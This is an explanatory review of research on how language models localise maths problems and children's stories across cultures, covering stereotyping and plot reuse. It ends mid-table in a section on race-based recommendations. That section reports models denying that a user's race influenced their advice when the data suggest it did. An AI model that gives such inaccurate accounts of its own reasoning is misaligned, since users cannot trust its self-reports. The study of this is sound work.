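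The repetition is also fairly easy to reduce. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had the model write each story with placeholders and then suggest several sets of names. A program chose from these, tending to pick names it had seldom used before, and the rate of shared names fell to 0.4%. Banning the most common names worked much less well, because new favourites replaced them and the share of names that appear in civil registries more than halved. A localisation tool could keep a similar record of names, but its problems would be more varied and no less superficial.

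### Three models, different details

A teacher who switches from one model to another will often get different details. All three models made the same type of change in 62.5% of cases, but they also produced the same value in only 33.5%. For example, all three might localise "Sarah" for Italian pupils, but one might use Giulia, another Sofia and the third Chiara. Claude localised the most, GPT-4.1 preserved the most, and Gemini most often replaced a detail with one of a different type.

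Suchdev and Lovato conclude that choosing a model is a cultural decision. They accept that several substitutes can be equally valid, and disagreement between models worries them mainly because each model also uses its own narrow range of substitutes. But some of the disagreement may be chance. They set the temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies between runs, to 0.7, and did not measure how often a model makes the same substitution when run again. If Claude replaces "Sarah" with a different name on a second run, a difference between Claude's and Gemini's choices is weaker evidence that the models differ.

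The kinds of change the models made varied more by country than by language. Suchdev and Lovato compared the mix of labels in each pair of languages on a scale from 0, for identical, to 1, for completely different. Urdu and Sindhi were 0.18 apart and Italian and Sicilian 0.23, while pairs of one Italian and one South Asian language were 0.30 to 0.39 apart. A pupil reading in Sicilian therefore gets much the same kinds of change as one reading in Italian, although the measure doesn't cover which names and foods the models chose.

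### Taka in India and eggs at Eid

The prompt for Bengali specified pupils in India, but Suchdev and Lovato found taka, the currency of Bangladesh, in 77 of 101 currency cases. The Hindi translations used Indian rupees every time. One Bengali version also replaced a Western song with "Amar Sonar Bangla", the national anthem of Bangladesh. The researchers interpret the taka and the anthem as signs that the models associated Bengali with the wrong country.

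If so, the taka is a surface error. In drawing their distinction, the educators assumed that even a token lesson gets the food and the holiday right, and currency is even easier to look up. A model that gets it wrong falls short of even the surface adaptation that Banks and Ladson-Billings criticised.

But the count makes the finding look more secure than it is. Bengali speakers in India also call the rupee *taka*, and the word appears in the Bengali text on Indian banknotes. Rabindranath Tagore wrote the song "Amar Sonar Bangla" in 1905, decades before Bangladesh existed, and Indian Bengalis know it too. Neither annotator was proficient in Bengali, although they consulted colleagues about ambiguous cases. A Bengali reader could help settle the question by checking whether the amounts carry the sign for the Indian rupee (₹) or the Bangladeshi taka (৳).

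The same case shows why entropy cannot measure accuracy. Suppose the 77 cases do refer to the wrong currency and the other 24 all use rupees. Entropy would be zero if every problem used rupees, but the mistake raises it to about 0.79 bits because it adds variety.

In the clearest failure, an Easter egg hunt in one source problem became an "egg search competition on Eid" in Urdu and Sindhi. The translations replaced the Christian holiday with a Muslim one but kept the egg hunt, which is not an Eid tradition, so pupils in Pakistan would read about a familiar festival with a custom they have never seen. Suchdev and Lovato do not report how many of the translations made this change.

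A model can make a structural adaptation of a story without changing the arithmetic, so the need to keep the maths fixed does not excuse the result. Children in Pakistan, for example, receive gifts of money, called Eidi, from older relatives at Eid. A problem about cousins counting their Eidi could use the same numbers and operations as one about children counting eggs. To write it, the model would need to know both what children do at Eid and when Eid belongs in a story.

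### What a teacher would have done

The five labels describe changes without judging them. A change counts as "localised" if the new detail is of the same kind as the old one, whether the choice is perfect or absurd. A second annotator independently labelled 15% of the data and agreed with the first in 91% of cases (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.86). This is good evidence that other people could apply the labels in the same way, but it doesn't show that pupils would find the problems natural. The researchers plan to ask native speakers of all seven languages about this.

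Suchdev and Lovato cite research describing how teachers change names, foods, settings, activities, family references and celebrations, and the models changed many of the same things. Teachers and models may differ on activities, since the models localised only 32% of them. But no teacher adapted the same 60 problems, so nobody can say whether a teacher would have changed more.

Teachers have raised a similar point. In a discussion reproduced in *Practitioner Voices Summit* (2026), one teacher reports that ChatGPT described the wages and names in its culturally responsive problems as fictional but "plausible". Another remarks that most maths problems are made up anyway. Textbooks are not a safe standard for comparison, because research cited in *Should There be a Teacher In-the-Loop?* (2026) found cultural bias in their characters' names, gender roles and activities.

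The study is also a weak test of token adaptation because the maths has to stay fixed and many of these problems need little beyond new names and prices. The method weakens the test further because it tracks details one at a time. If a model had rewritten the egg hunt as a story about Eidi, the annotator would have recorded a few changed or missing items, but not that the story was new. The study therefore supports the first prediction mainly through examples such as the eggs. It used one prompt, so it does not show whether the models would have changed more if a teacher had invited them to rewrite the scenario.

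### Newer models

The three models date from mid-2025, and no published study seems to have repeated the experiment on models from 2026. The closest evidence comes from *Cultivar*, a machine translation test set by Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026). They used GPT-5.5 to adapt 200 general sentences to each of 27 combinations of language and place, for example by replacing people, organisations and events with local ones. A person who lived or had lived in the place then reviewed each set.

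On average, reviewers accepted 70% of the sentences unchanged, edited about 28% and restored the original in under 2%. The reviewer for Bengali in India kept 146 of 200 sentences unchanged. The number kept ranged from 193 for Filipino in the Philippines to 68 for Mongolian in Mongolia, with an outlier of one for Hindi sentences set in Germany. Each set had only one reviewer, so some of this variation may reflect how strict each person was.

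GPT-5.5 can therefore produce many replacements that an informed reader leaves unchanged, though well over a quarter still needed work. These results cannot show whether it would change more than surface details on its own, because Chen and colleagues instructed it to preserve sentence structure wherever possible.

### Can models solve the adapted problems?

Karim, Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Cultural Translation*, tested whether models can still solve GSM8K problems when the cultural details change. They rewrote 1,198 problems in English for Pakistan, Haiti, Moldova, Somalia, Suriname and Solomon Islands, and gave them to 14 models. They counted a problem as solved only if the model got it right in all three attempts. All 14 models did worse on every country's version than on the originals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points and Llama 3.1-8B's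 by up to 5.9. The largest drop was 6.3 points, for Phi-3 Medium on the Solomon Islands version.

Unfamiliar culture may not be the only cause of the models' errors, because some of the replacements damaged the problems. Karim and colleagues used a script to insert entries from hand-made lists into templates. In a problem about boxes of chocolate bars, the Pakistani version has two women selling "64 Sai bhaji", a spinach and lentil stew that isn't sold by the piece. The researchers also report that models miscalculated when terms such as *jija* replaced "wife", but *jija* means a sister's husband. A model that gets such a problem wrong may be reacting to the bad substitution. These examples also show that people can localise problems mechanically without a language model.

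Tomar, Sahoo and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free*, adapted American maths problems for India, China, Korea, Japan and several African countries, and tested six open models with five styles of prompt. Models mostly did best on the American originals, but the gap depended heavily on the prompt. With the plainest prompt, Llama 3.1-8B solved 74% of the originals and 49% of the Japanese versions, but with another prompt it solved 71% of each. Gemma 2-9B solved 9% of the originals with the plainest prompt and 83% with a different one, so some scores probably reflect trouble with the instructions more than with maths or culture.

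In *Bridging the Culture Gap* (2025), Azime, Belay and colleagues replaced names, organisations and currencies in problems translated into 18 languages, most of them African. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by as much as 9%. But GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3-70B did better on English problems with the same local details than on the originals, so a general weakness with unfamiliar names probably doesn't explain the drop. Gemini 1.5 Pro often left the original names in place when the researchers simply asked it to localise a problem. The newer models in Suchdev and Lovato's study replaced 96% of names.

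The drop in accuracy has largely disappeared for stronger models. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues, 2026) compared translated and localised versions of 250 problems in Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties. Average accuracy across 11 models was 65.5% on the translated problems and 63.4% on the localised ones, but GPT-5.4 scored 89.1% and 89.7%. Three Gemma 4 models got one version right and the other wrong in 8.8% of pairs, even though their average accuracy was only 1.2 points lower on the localised problems. Some of those results would have differed even if the researchers had run the same version twice.

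All four test sets keep the American story and replace details in it, so they measure how models handle surface adaptation. Azime and colleagues call for problems that centre on the community's own activities. A class in Karachi might work out when each member of a savings committee receives the pot, instead of solving a problem about an American bake sale in which a child has been given a Pakistani name.

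## Does a story's assigned culture reach its plot?

The first prediction is that visible details change while the organisation of the text stays the same. Stories test this more fairly than maths problems because they leave more open. A request for a story about sharing for a Pakistani child, for example, doesn't fix the setting, the conflict or the ending.

Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, collected about 600,000 children's stories to find out how models adapt them. They distinguish two kinds of localisation. Templated localisation inserts cultural markers, such as names and foods, into a narrative that is otherwise the same for every culture. In holistic localisation, culture also shapes the plot, setting, themes and values. Two invented stories about sharing illustrate the difference. The first is templated:

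> Ayesha and her brother Hamza both wanted the last gulab jamun. Ayesha remembered what Dadi had told her about sharing. She cut the sweet in half, and it tasted twice as good.

With Emma and Jack, a cupcake and Grandma, the same story would work in Cleveland. The second is holistic:

> The power went out with one over left in the final. Ayesha's flat had the only working battery in the building, and it could run the television now or the bedroom fan all night. Her grandmother propped the front door open. Eleven neighbours watched the last six balls from the floor, and nobody in the flat slept well in the heat.

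This plot depends on a power cut, a hot night and neighbours who live close enough to walk in, so changing the names would not be enough to set it in Cleveland. Depending on its setting doesn't make the story good, and readers in Karachi may well be tired of stories about power cuts.

### Masking the words that give a nationality away

Bhatt and colleagues asked five models for children's stories in English, naming a topic and the child's nationality in each prompt. They took 35 of the 125 topics from an earlier study and based the other 90, such as corruption and recognition, on frameworks for comparing values between countries, including the World Values Survey. With 193 nationalities and five stories per prompt, each model wrote 120,625 stories.

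The researchers first scored how strongly each word goes with each nationality, using normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). The standard formula for a word *w* and a nationality *c* is

NPMI(*w*, *c*) = log [ *p*(*w*, *c*) / (*p*(*w*) × *p*(*c*)) ] ÷ −log *p*(*w*, *c*)

Here *p*(*w*) is the word's share of all the text, *p*(*c*) is the share of the text that comes from stories for that nationality, and *p*(*w*, *c*) is the share made up of that word in those stories. The fraction in square brackets compares how often the word and the nationality occur together with how often they would by chance. Dividing by −log *p*(*w*, *c*) puts the score on a scale from −1 to 1.

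Suppose stories for Indian children make up 1% of the text, and the name Arjun is one word in 10,000 and appears only in those stories. The fraction is 0.0001 / (0.0001 × 0.01), or 100. With base-10 logarithms, the score is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. A word such as "the", which is about equally common in stories for every nationality, scores about 0.

The researchers had already trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to identify the nationality for which a model had written a story. Next, they masked the highest-scoring words, replacing each with the same blank, and checked how well the classifier did as they masked more words. They measured this with F1, which combines the share of the classifier's guesses for a nationality that are right with the share of that nationality's stories it correctly identifies. A perfect classifier scores 1.

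For GPT-4o mini, F1 was 0.968 on complete stories and fell to about 0.005, the level of random guessing, once the top 11% of words were masked. The share of words that had to be masked to reach that level was also 11% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 9% for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, and 17% for Llama 3.1 8B. Masking random words lowered F1 more slowly.

A classifier could also fail because the masked stories have nothing in common, so Bhatt and colleagues lastly measured how similar the stories are. One measure is the longest sequence of words that two stories share, divided by the length of the stories. They call this the longest common subsequence in their results, which would allow gaps between the words, but they describe an unbroken run when explaining the method, which fits the low scores better. The other measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of four-word sequences that appear in both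 stories divided by the number that appear in either.

The table gives the results on the first measure for pairs of stories about the same topic.

| Model | Words masked | Different nationalities, before masking | Different nationalities, after masking | Same nationality, after masking | Different ÷ same, after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 0.0252 | 0.0307 | 0.0379 | 0.81 |
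| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 0.0135 | 0.0161 | 0.0188 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9% | 0.0114 | 0.0129 | 0.0152 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 0.0122 | 0.0136 | 0.0143 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 0.0180 | 0.0222 | 0.0290 | 0.77 |

Masking cultural markers, such as names, made stories for different nationalities more alike in every model, and the overlap in their four-word sequences rose too. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the models mostly insert these markers into a shared template. The phrase "there lived a young boy named", followed by a masked name, appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities. The name was Timmy in American stories, Liwei in Chinese ones and Arjun in Indian ones.

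Two stories for the same nationality come from an identical prompt, so the differences between them show how much a model's writing varies by chance. With all the names and foods in place, two GPT-4o mini stories for different nationalities had 78% as much in common as two for the same nationality, and after masking they had 86% as much. Changing the child's nationality therefore added fairly little to the variation in wording that the model produces anyway.

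### What the classifier may have missed

The classifier's failure on masked stories is weaker evidence, because Bhatt and colleagues trained it on complete ones. A classifier can do very well on complete stories by learning which names go with which country, and it gains little from also learning about plots. It may then fail on masked stories even if their plots differ. Training a new classifier on masked stories would be a better test, but each nationality has its own list of masked words, so the classifier could identify the nationality from the pattern of blanks.

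The similarity scores suggest that some trace of nationality remains after masking. In all five models, two stories for the same nationality were more alike than two for different nationalities.

The 11% figure is a share of the vocabulary, meaning the distinct words in the whole collection, not a share of the words in a story. If the vocabulary had 20,000 words, 11% would be 2,200 words for each nationality, far more than a set of names and dishes. The markers include "vegetarian" for India and "punctual" for Germany, which the researchers also examined as possible stereotypes. Such words can describe what a character does and how a story turns out.

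In the story about the power cut, "battery", "fan" and "power" might all score highly for Pakistan. Masking them would delete much of the plot along with the markers. The classifier would then fail, making a holistic story look like a templated one.

Bhatt and colleagues expect that holistic stories would need much more masking before a classifier failed, but they did not test this on human-written stories. If masking 11% of the vocabulary also hid the difference between children's stories by Peruvian and Polish writers, the figure would be weak evidence about models.

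### Shared phrases and shared plots

The stories share little wording even after masking. If two stories each had 500 different four-word sequences, GPT-4o mini's average score across nationalities would mean that they shared about 16 sequences before masking and 20 afterwards. On the other measure, the longest shared run in a 600-word story would grow from about eight words to about ten, some of which may be blanks.

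Overlap on this scale could come from stock phrases. Two stories can both begin with a young boy who lived in a village and then have quite different plots, while others share a plot but no phrases. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured sequences of words, and they leave themes, events and values to later research.

As a control, they masked the same number of random words, and similarity across nationalities fell, from 0.0135 to 0.0097 for GPT-4o mini. They take this as further evidence of a template. But similarity would probably have fallen anyway, because masking random words can break many of the phrases that stories share. Masking words that belong to one nationality breaks few of them, since those words seldom appear in stories for another.

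For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) generated 11,800 stories with GPT-4o mini, 50 for each of 236 countries. Their prompt gave a nationality but no topic, so the stories' similarities cannot come from a shared topic. In most of the stories they read, the protagonist lives in or returns to a small town or village and solves the community's problem by reviving a tradition or organising a community event. In one Ghanaian story, young people absorbed in their smartphones have forgotten the old ways, and the protagonist organises a festival that revives those traditions. In many Norwegian stories, a forest spirit warns a girl called Freya or Astrid that the village and nature are out of balance, and she brings the villagers together.

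Rettberg and Wigers point out that Norway's best-known folktales have almost the opposite plot. Their hero, Askeladden (the Ash Lad), leaves home, outwits his opponents, wins the princess and half the kingdom, and never considers going back. The model's Norwegian stories are much closer to its American ones, in which a woman returns from the city to her small hometown. Old folktales are an imperfect standard for modern fiction, but the contrast shows that the model can add fjords and Norwegian names to a plot with no particular connection to Norway.

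Nationality changed some plots. In some Indian stories the protagonist wants to leave the village to get an education, although in many of these they return. In one Palestinian story, soldiers attack a group of young men near an olive grove. The villagers respond with marches, tree planting and a festival, but the soldiers return and the conflict is not resolved. Opponents in the Israeli stories are vaguer, such as a developer who wants to replace an olive grove with hotels. The source of the conflict varied between countries even where the stories kept the community event.

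These findings come from close reading of stories for four countries and samples from many others, and Rettberg and Wigers do not count how many of the 11,800 stories fit the pattern. Their prompt may also have encouraged the pattern, because a request for "a Norwegian story" with no subject invites a story about being Norwegian, and heritage is an obvious theme for one.

*Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026) compared 54 short texts by Claude Sonnet and Gemini with translations from three Indian traditions: the Rajasthani epic of Pabuji, classical Tamil Sangam poetry and Bengali folk tales. On average, the models' texts were closer in meaning to translations from the matching tradition than to those from the other two, so the models did not write one generic Indian story. But their texts for different traditions also resembled each other, scoring 0.52 to 0.66 on a measure where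 1 means the same meaning.

Rathore concludes that the models partly homogenise the traditions. This is plausible, but the study gives no comparable score for the original texts, so it is hard to tell whether 0.66 is high. It is also uncertain how close the stories are to the right tradition, because names such as Pabuji and Marwar appear in both the prompts and the originals.

Some evidence points the other way, although it concerns language, not nationality. In *Same Lesson, Different Story*, Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues (2026) had four models generate about 13,000 short narratives based on 414 proverbs in 15 languages. They compared the narratives based on an original proverb with those based on its translation. The lesson mostly stayed the same, but which characters acted and which held power often changed. A model can therefore change more than names when the language changes. It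 is less clear how often this happens, since the researchers chose their detailed examples partly because they showed such changes.

### Do models reuse plots for everyone?

GPT-4o mini may write much the same plot for Ghana, Norway and the United States because it writes that plot for everyone. Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, provide good evidence for this explanation. They had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, write stories from the same 44 prompts, taken from a Reddit forum where people write stories based on one another's ideas. They did not vary nationality.

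Annotators in India and Nigeria read three stories written from the same prompt and chose which of two had a plot closer to the third. When the third story was by a model, they chose a story by a different model over a human one 91% of the time. An automated version of the test covered all ten models. For most models, a second story by the same model was rated closer in plot than the alternative in 80 to 90% of comparisons. For human stories, the figure was only 31%.

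The last comparison is a little unfair to the models because the human stories came from different people, and one person writing twice might also repeat a plot. The 91% figure doesn't have this problem because it compares stories from different models. Asking the models for a story as different as possible from the earlier ones had little effect.

Other studies find similar habits. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that 88.3% of 20,000 stories from four models contained at least one of 11 words, including characters' names, places and professions. Models also tend to keep the plot when they revise a story. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), people who revised stories to make them more creative often dropped or transformed parts of the plot, while models mostly paraphrased and elaborated, so a summary of the story barely changed.

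These results partly address another weakness of the masking study, the age of its models. GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2023, and three of the other four are small or mid-sized. A newer model might adapt stories more thoroughly, but Thennal and Hatzel found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 still reuse plots. They think that larger models and further training push stories towards a generic average. Adding a nationality to the prompt probably wouldn't undo this, though nobody in these studies tested it on those two models.

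If a model produces the same story for everyone, that would not refute the first prediction, which concerns what changes in a text and not why. But it would change the diagnosis, because the model would need more varied plots before it needed more cultural knowledge.

But models do change their plots when a prompt is detailed enough. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) inferred 10,272 premises from published short stories and had five models write a story from each. It coded the stories for 304 features, such as how often the narrative jumps in time and whether the protagonist's choices bring about the ending. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (Sedaghat Payam, 2026) compared stories by different models on 213 of these features, leaving out style and setting. Pairs of stories from the same premise were about 41% closer than pairs from similar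 but different premises.

Sedaghat Payam uses this figure to study how far models converge, and warns that a shared prompt can make stories alike. The warning also applies to the masking study, which compares only stories on the same topic. The figure also implies that changing the premise changes a story's organisation considerably. A nationality may give a model too little information to change its usual plot. A parent could get the story about the power cut by describing a power cut, but then the parent, not the model, would have done the structural adaptation.

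Features like those in *StoryScope* could test plots more directly than masked words can. Russell and colleagues' classifier distinguished human stories from models' stories with an F1 of 0.932 without using any information about style. Researchers could test whether a similar classifier can predict a story's assigned nationality from its plot alone. They could also request stories for a shy child or a child who lives on a farm, to help show whether the model reuses its plot whatever the prompt says about the child.

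## Are the added details stereotypes, and whose?

The third prediction is that when a model adds local details to its usual plot, the details it chooses match outsiders' stereotypes of a community better than what the community's members care about. But a detail can also be wrong without being a stereotype, or accurate but tiresome.

Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *TALES*, collected examples of these differences. They showed 24 people at an academic institution in India stories that GPT-4 had written about the places they came from, and asked them what looked wrong. Their comments help to separate four cases:

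- *Accurate and relevant.* A story about a wedding in Kolkata could have mentioned alpana, the local decorative art. The model wrote "rangoli" instead, which one reader considered too generic.
- *Accurate but overused.* One story mentioned jasmine so much that a reader could not see the reason for it.
- *Stereotyped.* Another story called filter coffee "a staple in every South Indian household". A reader replied that many people there prefer tea.
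- *False.* A character called her aunt "Phuphaji", a word for the husband of one's father's sister.

Overuse and stereotyping are hard to see in a single text. One character in Chennai who drinks filter coffee is unremarkable, but if every character in Chennai drinks it, the stories together give a false picture of the city, even though none of them contains a mistake.

### What Indian readers objected to

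For the main part of *TALES*, Bhagat and colleagues hired 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages across India. Each read five stories of about 1,000 words set in the place they knew best, some in English and some in their own language. Six models wrote the 540 stories. The annotators marked problems in seven categories: cultural inaccuracies, unlikely scenarios, clichés, oversimplifications, factual errors, linguistic errors and logical errors.

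Readers marked at least one passage in 88% of the stories, and 5.4 passages per story on average. These figures also count bad grammar and plot holes, so they don't measure stereotyping. Linguistic errors were the most common fault in Indian-language stories. In English stories the most common fault was cultural inaccuracy, at 0.8 passages per story, so readers marked them for false details more often than for clichés.

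The clichés bear on the third prediction. Readers in the first part of the study complained that stories relied on what outsiders know about a place. In a story set in Rajasthan, schoolchildren wore festival clothes, and in one set in Kerala, a school had its own group for Kathakali, a highly specialised form of dance. One reader concluded, "I would say the writer is not from India."

The prompts for the main study invited similar details. One asked for a story about a tourist whom a family welcomes into its way of life, and another for a story about a teenager who feels cut off from their cultural roots. A human writer given the same instructions might also describe festival clothes, but Bhagat and colleagues did not have annotators read stories by Indian authors for comparison. They accept that more detailed prompts could change the error rates.

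Readers from a community are not always right about it either. One annotator marked a character's red silk sari as a mistake because the sari is not the traditional dress of Assamese women. But a woman in Assam can wear a sari to a party, and a story in which she could wear only traditional dress would be more stereotyped. Only one annotator read each story, so nobody else could object to such judgements.

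Differences between places and models are more informative, because the same kind of reader judged both sides of each comparison. Stories set in towns and villages with fewer than 100,000 people had about one more marked passage than stories set in cities of over a million. Gemini 2.5 Pro included the most cultural items, 87 per story, and annotators found fault with only 4.5% of them. Readers also found its stories the most relatable, rating them 4.1 out of 5. Llama 3.3 70B had slightly fewer marked passages per story than Gemini, but it included only 46 cultural items and scored 3.3 for relatability. A model can therefore avoid mistakes by being vague, but readers don't seem to find its stories more relatable as a result.

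Bhagat and colleagues also turned the marked passages into 1,683 questions to test whether the models had lacked the relevant facts. The models answered 77% of the English questions correctly and 60% of those in Indian languages. On English questions drawn from their own mistakes, GPT-4.1 scored 76% and Gemini 78%. Missing knowledge therefore explains only some of the errors, at least in English. However, the questions are easier than writing because they indicate where the problem is. Asking which of three Odia dishes does not belong at a wedding feast implies that one of them is wrong, and the model had no such hint when it wrote that the guests were served fermented rice.

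### Checking the markers against a list of stereotypes

Annotators can read hundreds of stories but not hundreds of thousands, so Bhatt and colleagues instead searched SeeGULL, a published list of national stereotypes, for the cultural markers they had identified by masking words. Language models generated SeeGULL's candidates, and people in each country and in North America then judged whether each was a stereotype.

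Bhatt and colleagues kept every entry that at least one person from the country or its region had recognised. If *V* is the set of markers for a nationality and *Z* the set of listed stereotypes about it, their score is

|*V* ∩ *Z*| / |*V*|

or the share of markers that appear on the list. For GPT-4o mini, Australia had the highest score, 1.93%, followed by the United States with 1.28% and India with 1.09%. Australia also came first for the other four models.

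These low scores are weak evidence that stereotypes are rare, because the scores could hardly have been much higher. A country can have thousands of markers. If it had 2,200 and SeeGULL listed 40 stereotypes about it, the score would be only 1.8% even if all 40 appeared among the markers. The score also depends on the length of the list, so Australia's first place may partly reflect a longer list.

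The list is also poorly suited to many added details, because the published examples of matches are mostly character traits, such as "punctual" for Germany and "witty" for India, whereas many markers are names of people and places. It would probably not detect an excess of jasmine or a stereotyped plot. Rettberg and Wigers argue that the sameness of AI-written plots is itself a form of bias, which researchers should consider alongside stereotyped representation. A word list cannot detect a formulaic plot, such as a Norwegian story in which a girl restores harmony to her village, if every word in the story is harmless.

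SeeGULL also rates how offensive each stereotype is, from −1 (inoffensive) through 0 (neutral) to 5 (most offensive). With GPT-4o mini, 61 countries had at least one match. On average, the matches were neutral or inoffensive for 42 countries and offensive for the other 19, which were mainly in Africa and West Asia. Tunisia and Syria had the highest average, 3.67, but the top ten also included Serbia, El Salvador, Ecuador and Poland.

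Some of these averages may depend on a single word. The examples given are "violent" for Syria, "beggar" for Bangladesh and "unreliable" for Gambia. A match also doesn't show how a story used the word. The beggar may be someone the hero helps, and "violent" may describe a storm. Still, a word counts as a marker only if it is unusually common in stories for that nationality. A parent in Dhaka might reasonably object that beggars keep turning up in stories for Bangladeshi children, even if they are portrayed sympathetically.

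The scores are little evidence of whose stereotypes these are. SeeGULL contains judgements by North Americans as well as by local people, but Bhatt and colleagues used only the local ones. Comparing the two sets would show whether the markers are closer to what North Americans believe than to what local people believe.

### What people say matters in their own culture

The other half of the third prediction concerns the priorities of a community's members. *Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) compared these priorities with models' descriptions for nine countries: Brazil, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico and South Korea. The priorities came from a survey that asked people which "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes" they considered most important in their culture.

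A program based on Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the answers into 11 facets of culture, plus a category for anything else. A country's *Cultural Importance Vector* lists the share of labels that each facet received there. For example, if half of a country's labels were for architecture, its entry for architecture would be 0.5. The table shows selected facets.

| Facet | Average share | Lowest | Highest |
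|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and physical spaces | 45% | Brazil, 32% | Japan, 56% |
| Social practices and customs | 14% | Italy, 7% | Indonesia, 21% |
| Cuisine | 7% | India, 1% | France, 14% |
| Values, norms, beliefs and morality | 7% | Mexico, 2% | Brazil, 12% |
| Communication | 6% | India, 1% | South Korea, 14% |
| Performance and art | 6% | Japan, 2% | Italy, 12% |
| Religious rituals | 3% | South Korea, 1% | India, 10% |
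| Fashion and style | 1% | Brazil, 0% | Indonesia, 6% |

For the models, the researchers wrote 85 prompts, such as "Tell me everything you know about [country]." Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each prompt five times, giving 425 answers per country from each model. A second program recorded which facets each answer mentioned. The facets' shares of all mentions form the *Cultural Representation Vector*.

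The researchers then measured how closely the two vectors agreed. GPT-4o came closest to residents' priorities in France, Italy and Mexico, Gemini came closest in the other six countries, and Claude had the lowest scores. For GPT-4o and Claude, agreement tended to be lower in countries more culturally distant from the United States, while Gemini showed no clear trend. With only nine countries, one or two unusual ones could produce or hide such a trend.

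The models' errors were also very similar. When the researchers subtracted residents' shares from each model's shares, the differences correlated at about 0.97 between any two models. The models also gave all facets similar weight, as an encyclopaedia would. The researchers attribute the shared errors to bias in the training data and suggest that the models portray cultures as a tourist would see them.

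The method could produce much of this result by itself. The instructions for labelling people's answers specified the one category that fitted best, although some published examples have several labels. The instructions for models' answers specified every facet mentioned. If an Italian replies "the Colosseum", all the weight goes to architecture. A model asked to tell everything it knows about Italy might write three paragraphs on buildings and one each on food, dress and sport. Architecture then gets a quarter of the weight, although it takes up half the text. Long answers that mention all 11 facets will give each a share close to 9%, whatever the model emphasises.

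If all three models have nearly flat profiles, their errors must also be nearly identical, because the researchers subtract the same residents' shares from each. A correlation of 0.97 is therefore weak evidence of a common bias. The researchers acknowledge that recording only whether an answer mentions a facet may miss how much the answer emphasises it, and that the people and the models answered different questions. The comparison would be much fairer if the researchers asked each model which three things matter most in a culture and labelled its reply by the same rules as a person's.

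Surprisingly, values received only 7% of residents' labels in the survey, although MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues conclude that models neglect deep-seated social and value-based priorities. Residents mostly named things a visitor could photograph. An Indonesian named the temple of Borobudur, and a South Korean named the 63 Building, a skyscraper in Seoul. One French person named the baguette, the beret and snails.

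The question mentions artifacts first, which may have encouraged such answers. A building can also stand for something less visible, as when one respondent in India mentioned temples because their signs and symbols pass on religious teaching. Even so, these answers look more like a guidebook than the models' descriptions do, which makes it harder to treat insiders' priorities and outsiders' stereotypes as opposites.

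### Bedtime stories that nobody asked to localise

Most of these experiments asked models to write about a place or for a nationality. The prompts in *Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) were more open. They described a parent and sometimes gave the child's gender, as in "I am a Christian father. Write a bedtime story for my child." GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral wrote 5,531 stories for parents of various nationalities, ethnicities and religions. Two people annotated 1,000 stories, and GPT-4o annotated the rest.

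The parent's identity had a large effect on where the stories took place. Of the stories for a "Middle-Eastern" parent, 76% were set in a desert, while 74% of those for a "white" parent were set somewhere magical. Nationality had a similar effect. Stories for American parents had a magical setting 40% of the time, compared with 2% for Egyptian parents, and 61% of the stories for Egyptian parents were set in the desert.

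The desert setting is accurate for most of Egypt's land, but most Egyptians live near the Nile, and many Egyptian children live in cities. Tajikistan is an even clearer case of an accurate but overused detail. The country is mountainous, and 99% of its stories took place in mountains. The word "dragon" was unusually common in stories for "Asian" parents, as was "ancestor" in stories for African-American parents. The name most strongly associated with African-American parents was Kofi, which is Ghanaian.

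Rooein and colleagues conclude that stories for non-Western children emphasize heritage, tradition and family far more than stories for Western children do. A classifier given the text identified whether a parent came from a developed or a developing country with 89% accuracy, compared with 54% for always guessing the more common answer. Words associated with developing countries included "wisdom", "land" and "river", while those for developed countries included "Luna", "forest" and "sparkling".

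Villages appeared in 82% of stories for Nigerian parents and 78% of stories for German parents, so this old-fashioned detail is weak evidence of a stereotype about Africa. Bedtime stories often take place in villages. The contrast between deserts and magical places is better evidence of stereotyping because it depends heavily on who the parent is.

A mother who says she is Egyptian may want the story to reflect that, and in a sample of 100 stories, 91 referred to the stated identity in their opening lines. But she has not said she wants a desert. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) sets out the rule that when a prompt leaves a child's interests open, changing the child's gender should not systematically restrict the abilities, activities or roles in the stories. By the same rule, an Egyptian child should be about as likely as an American one to hear about a magical forest. In *Biased Tales*, the stories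 for the Egyptian child added the desert but left out most of the magic.

### Advice that changes with a user's race

Setting a story in a desert may do little harm, but the same habit matters more in advice. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer et al., 2024) tested seven models with about 120,000 artificial requests for recommendations of American universities or of neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some requests stated the user's race ("keep in mind, I am Black"), some only hinted at it through dialect or by mentioning, for example, an organisation that mainly serves Black communities, and some gave no sign of it.

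The researchers looked up the racial make-up of each recommended place and averaged the share of people of the user's own race. They then had the user ask whether race had influenced the recommendations. The table shows the average share of Black residents in the neighbourhoods that four of the models recommended to Black users.

| Model | No sign of race | Race hinted or stated, influence denied | Race hinted or stated, influence admitted |
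|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 15.9% | 35.6% |
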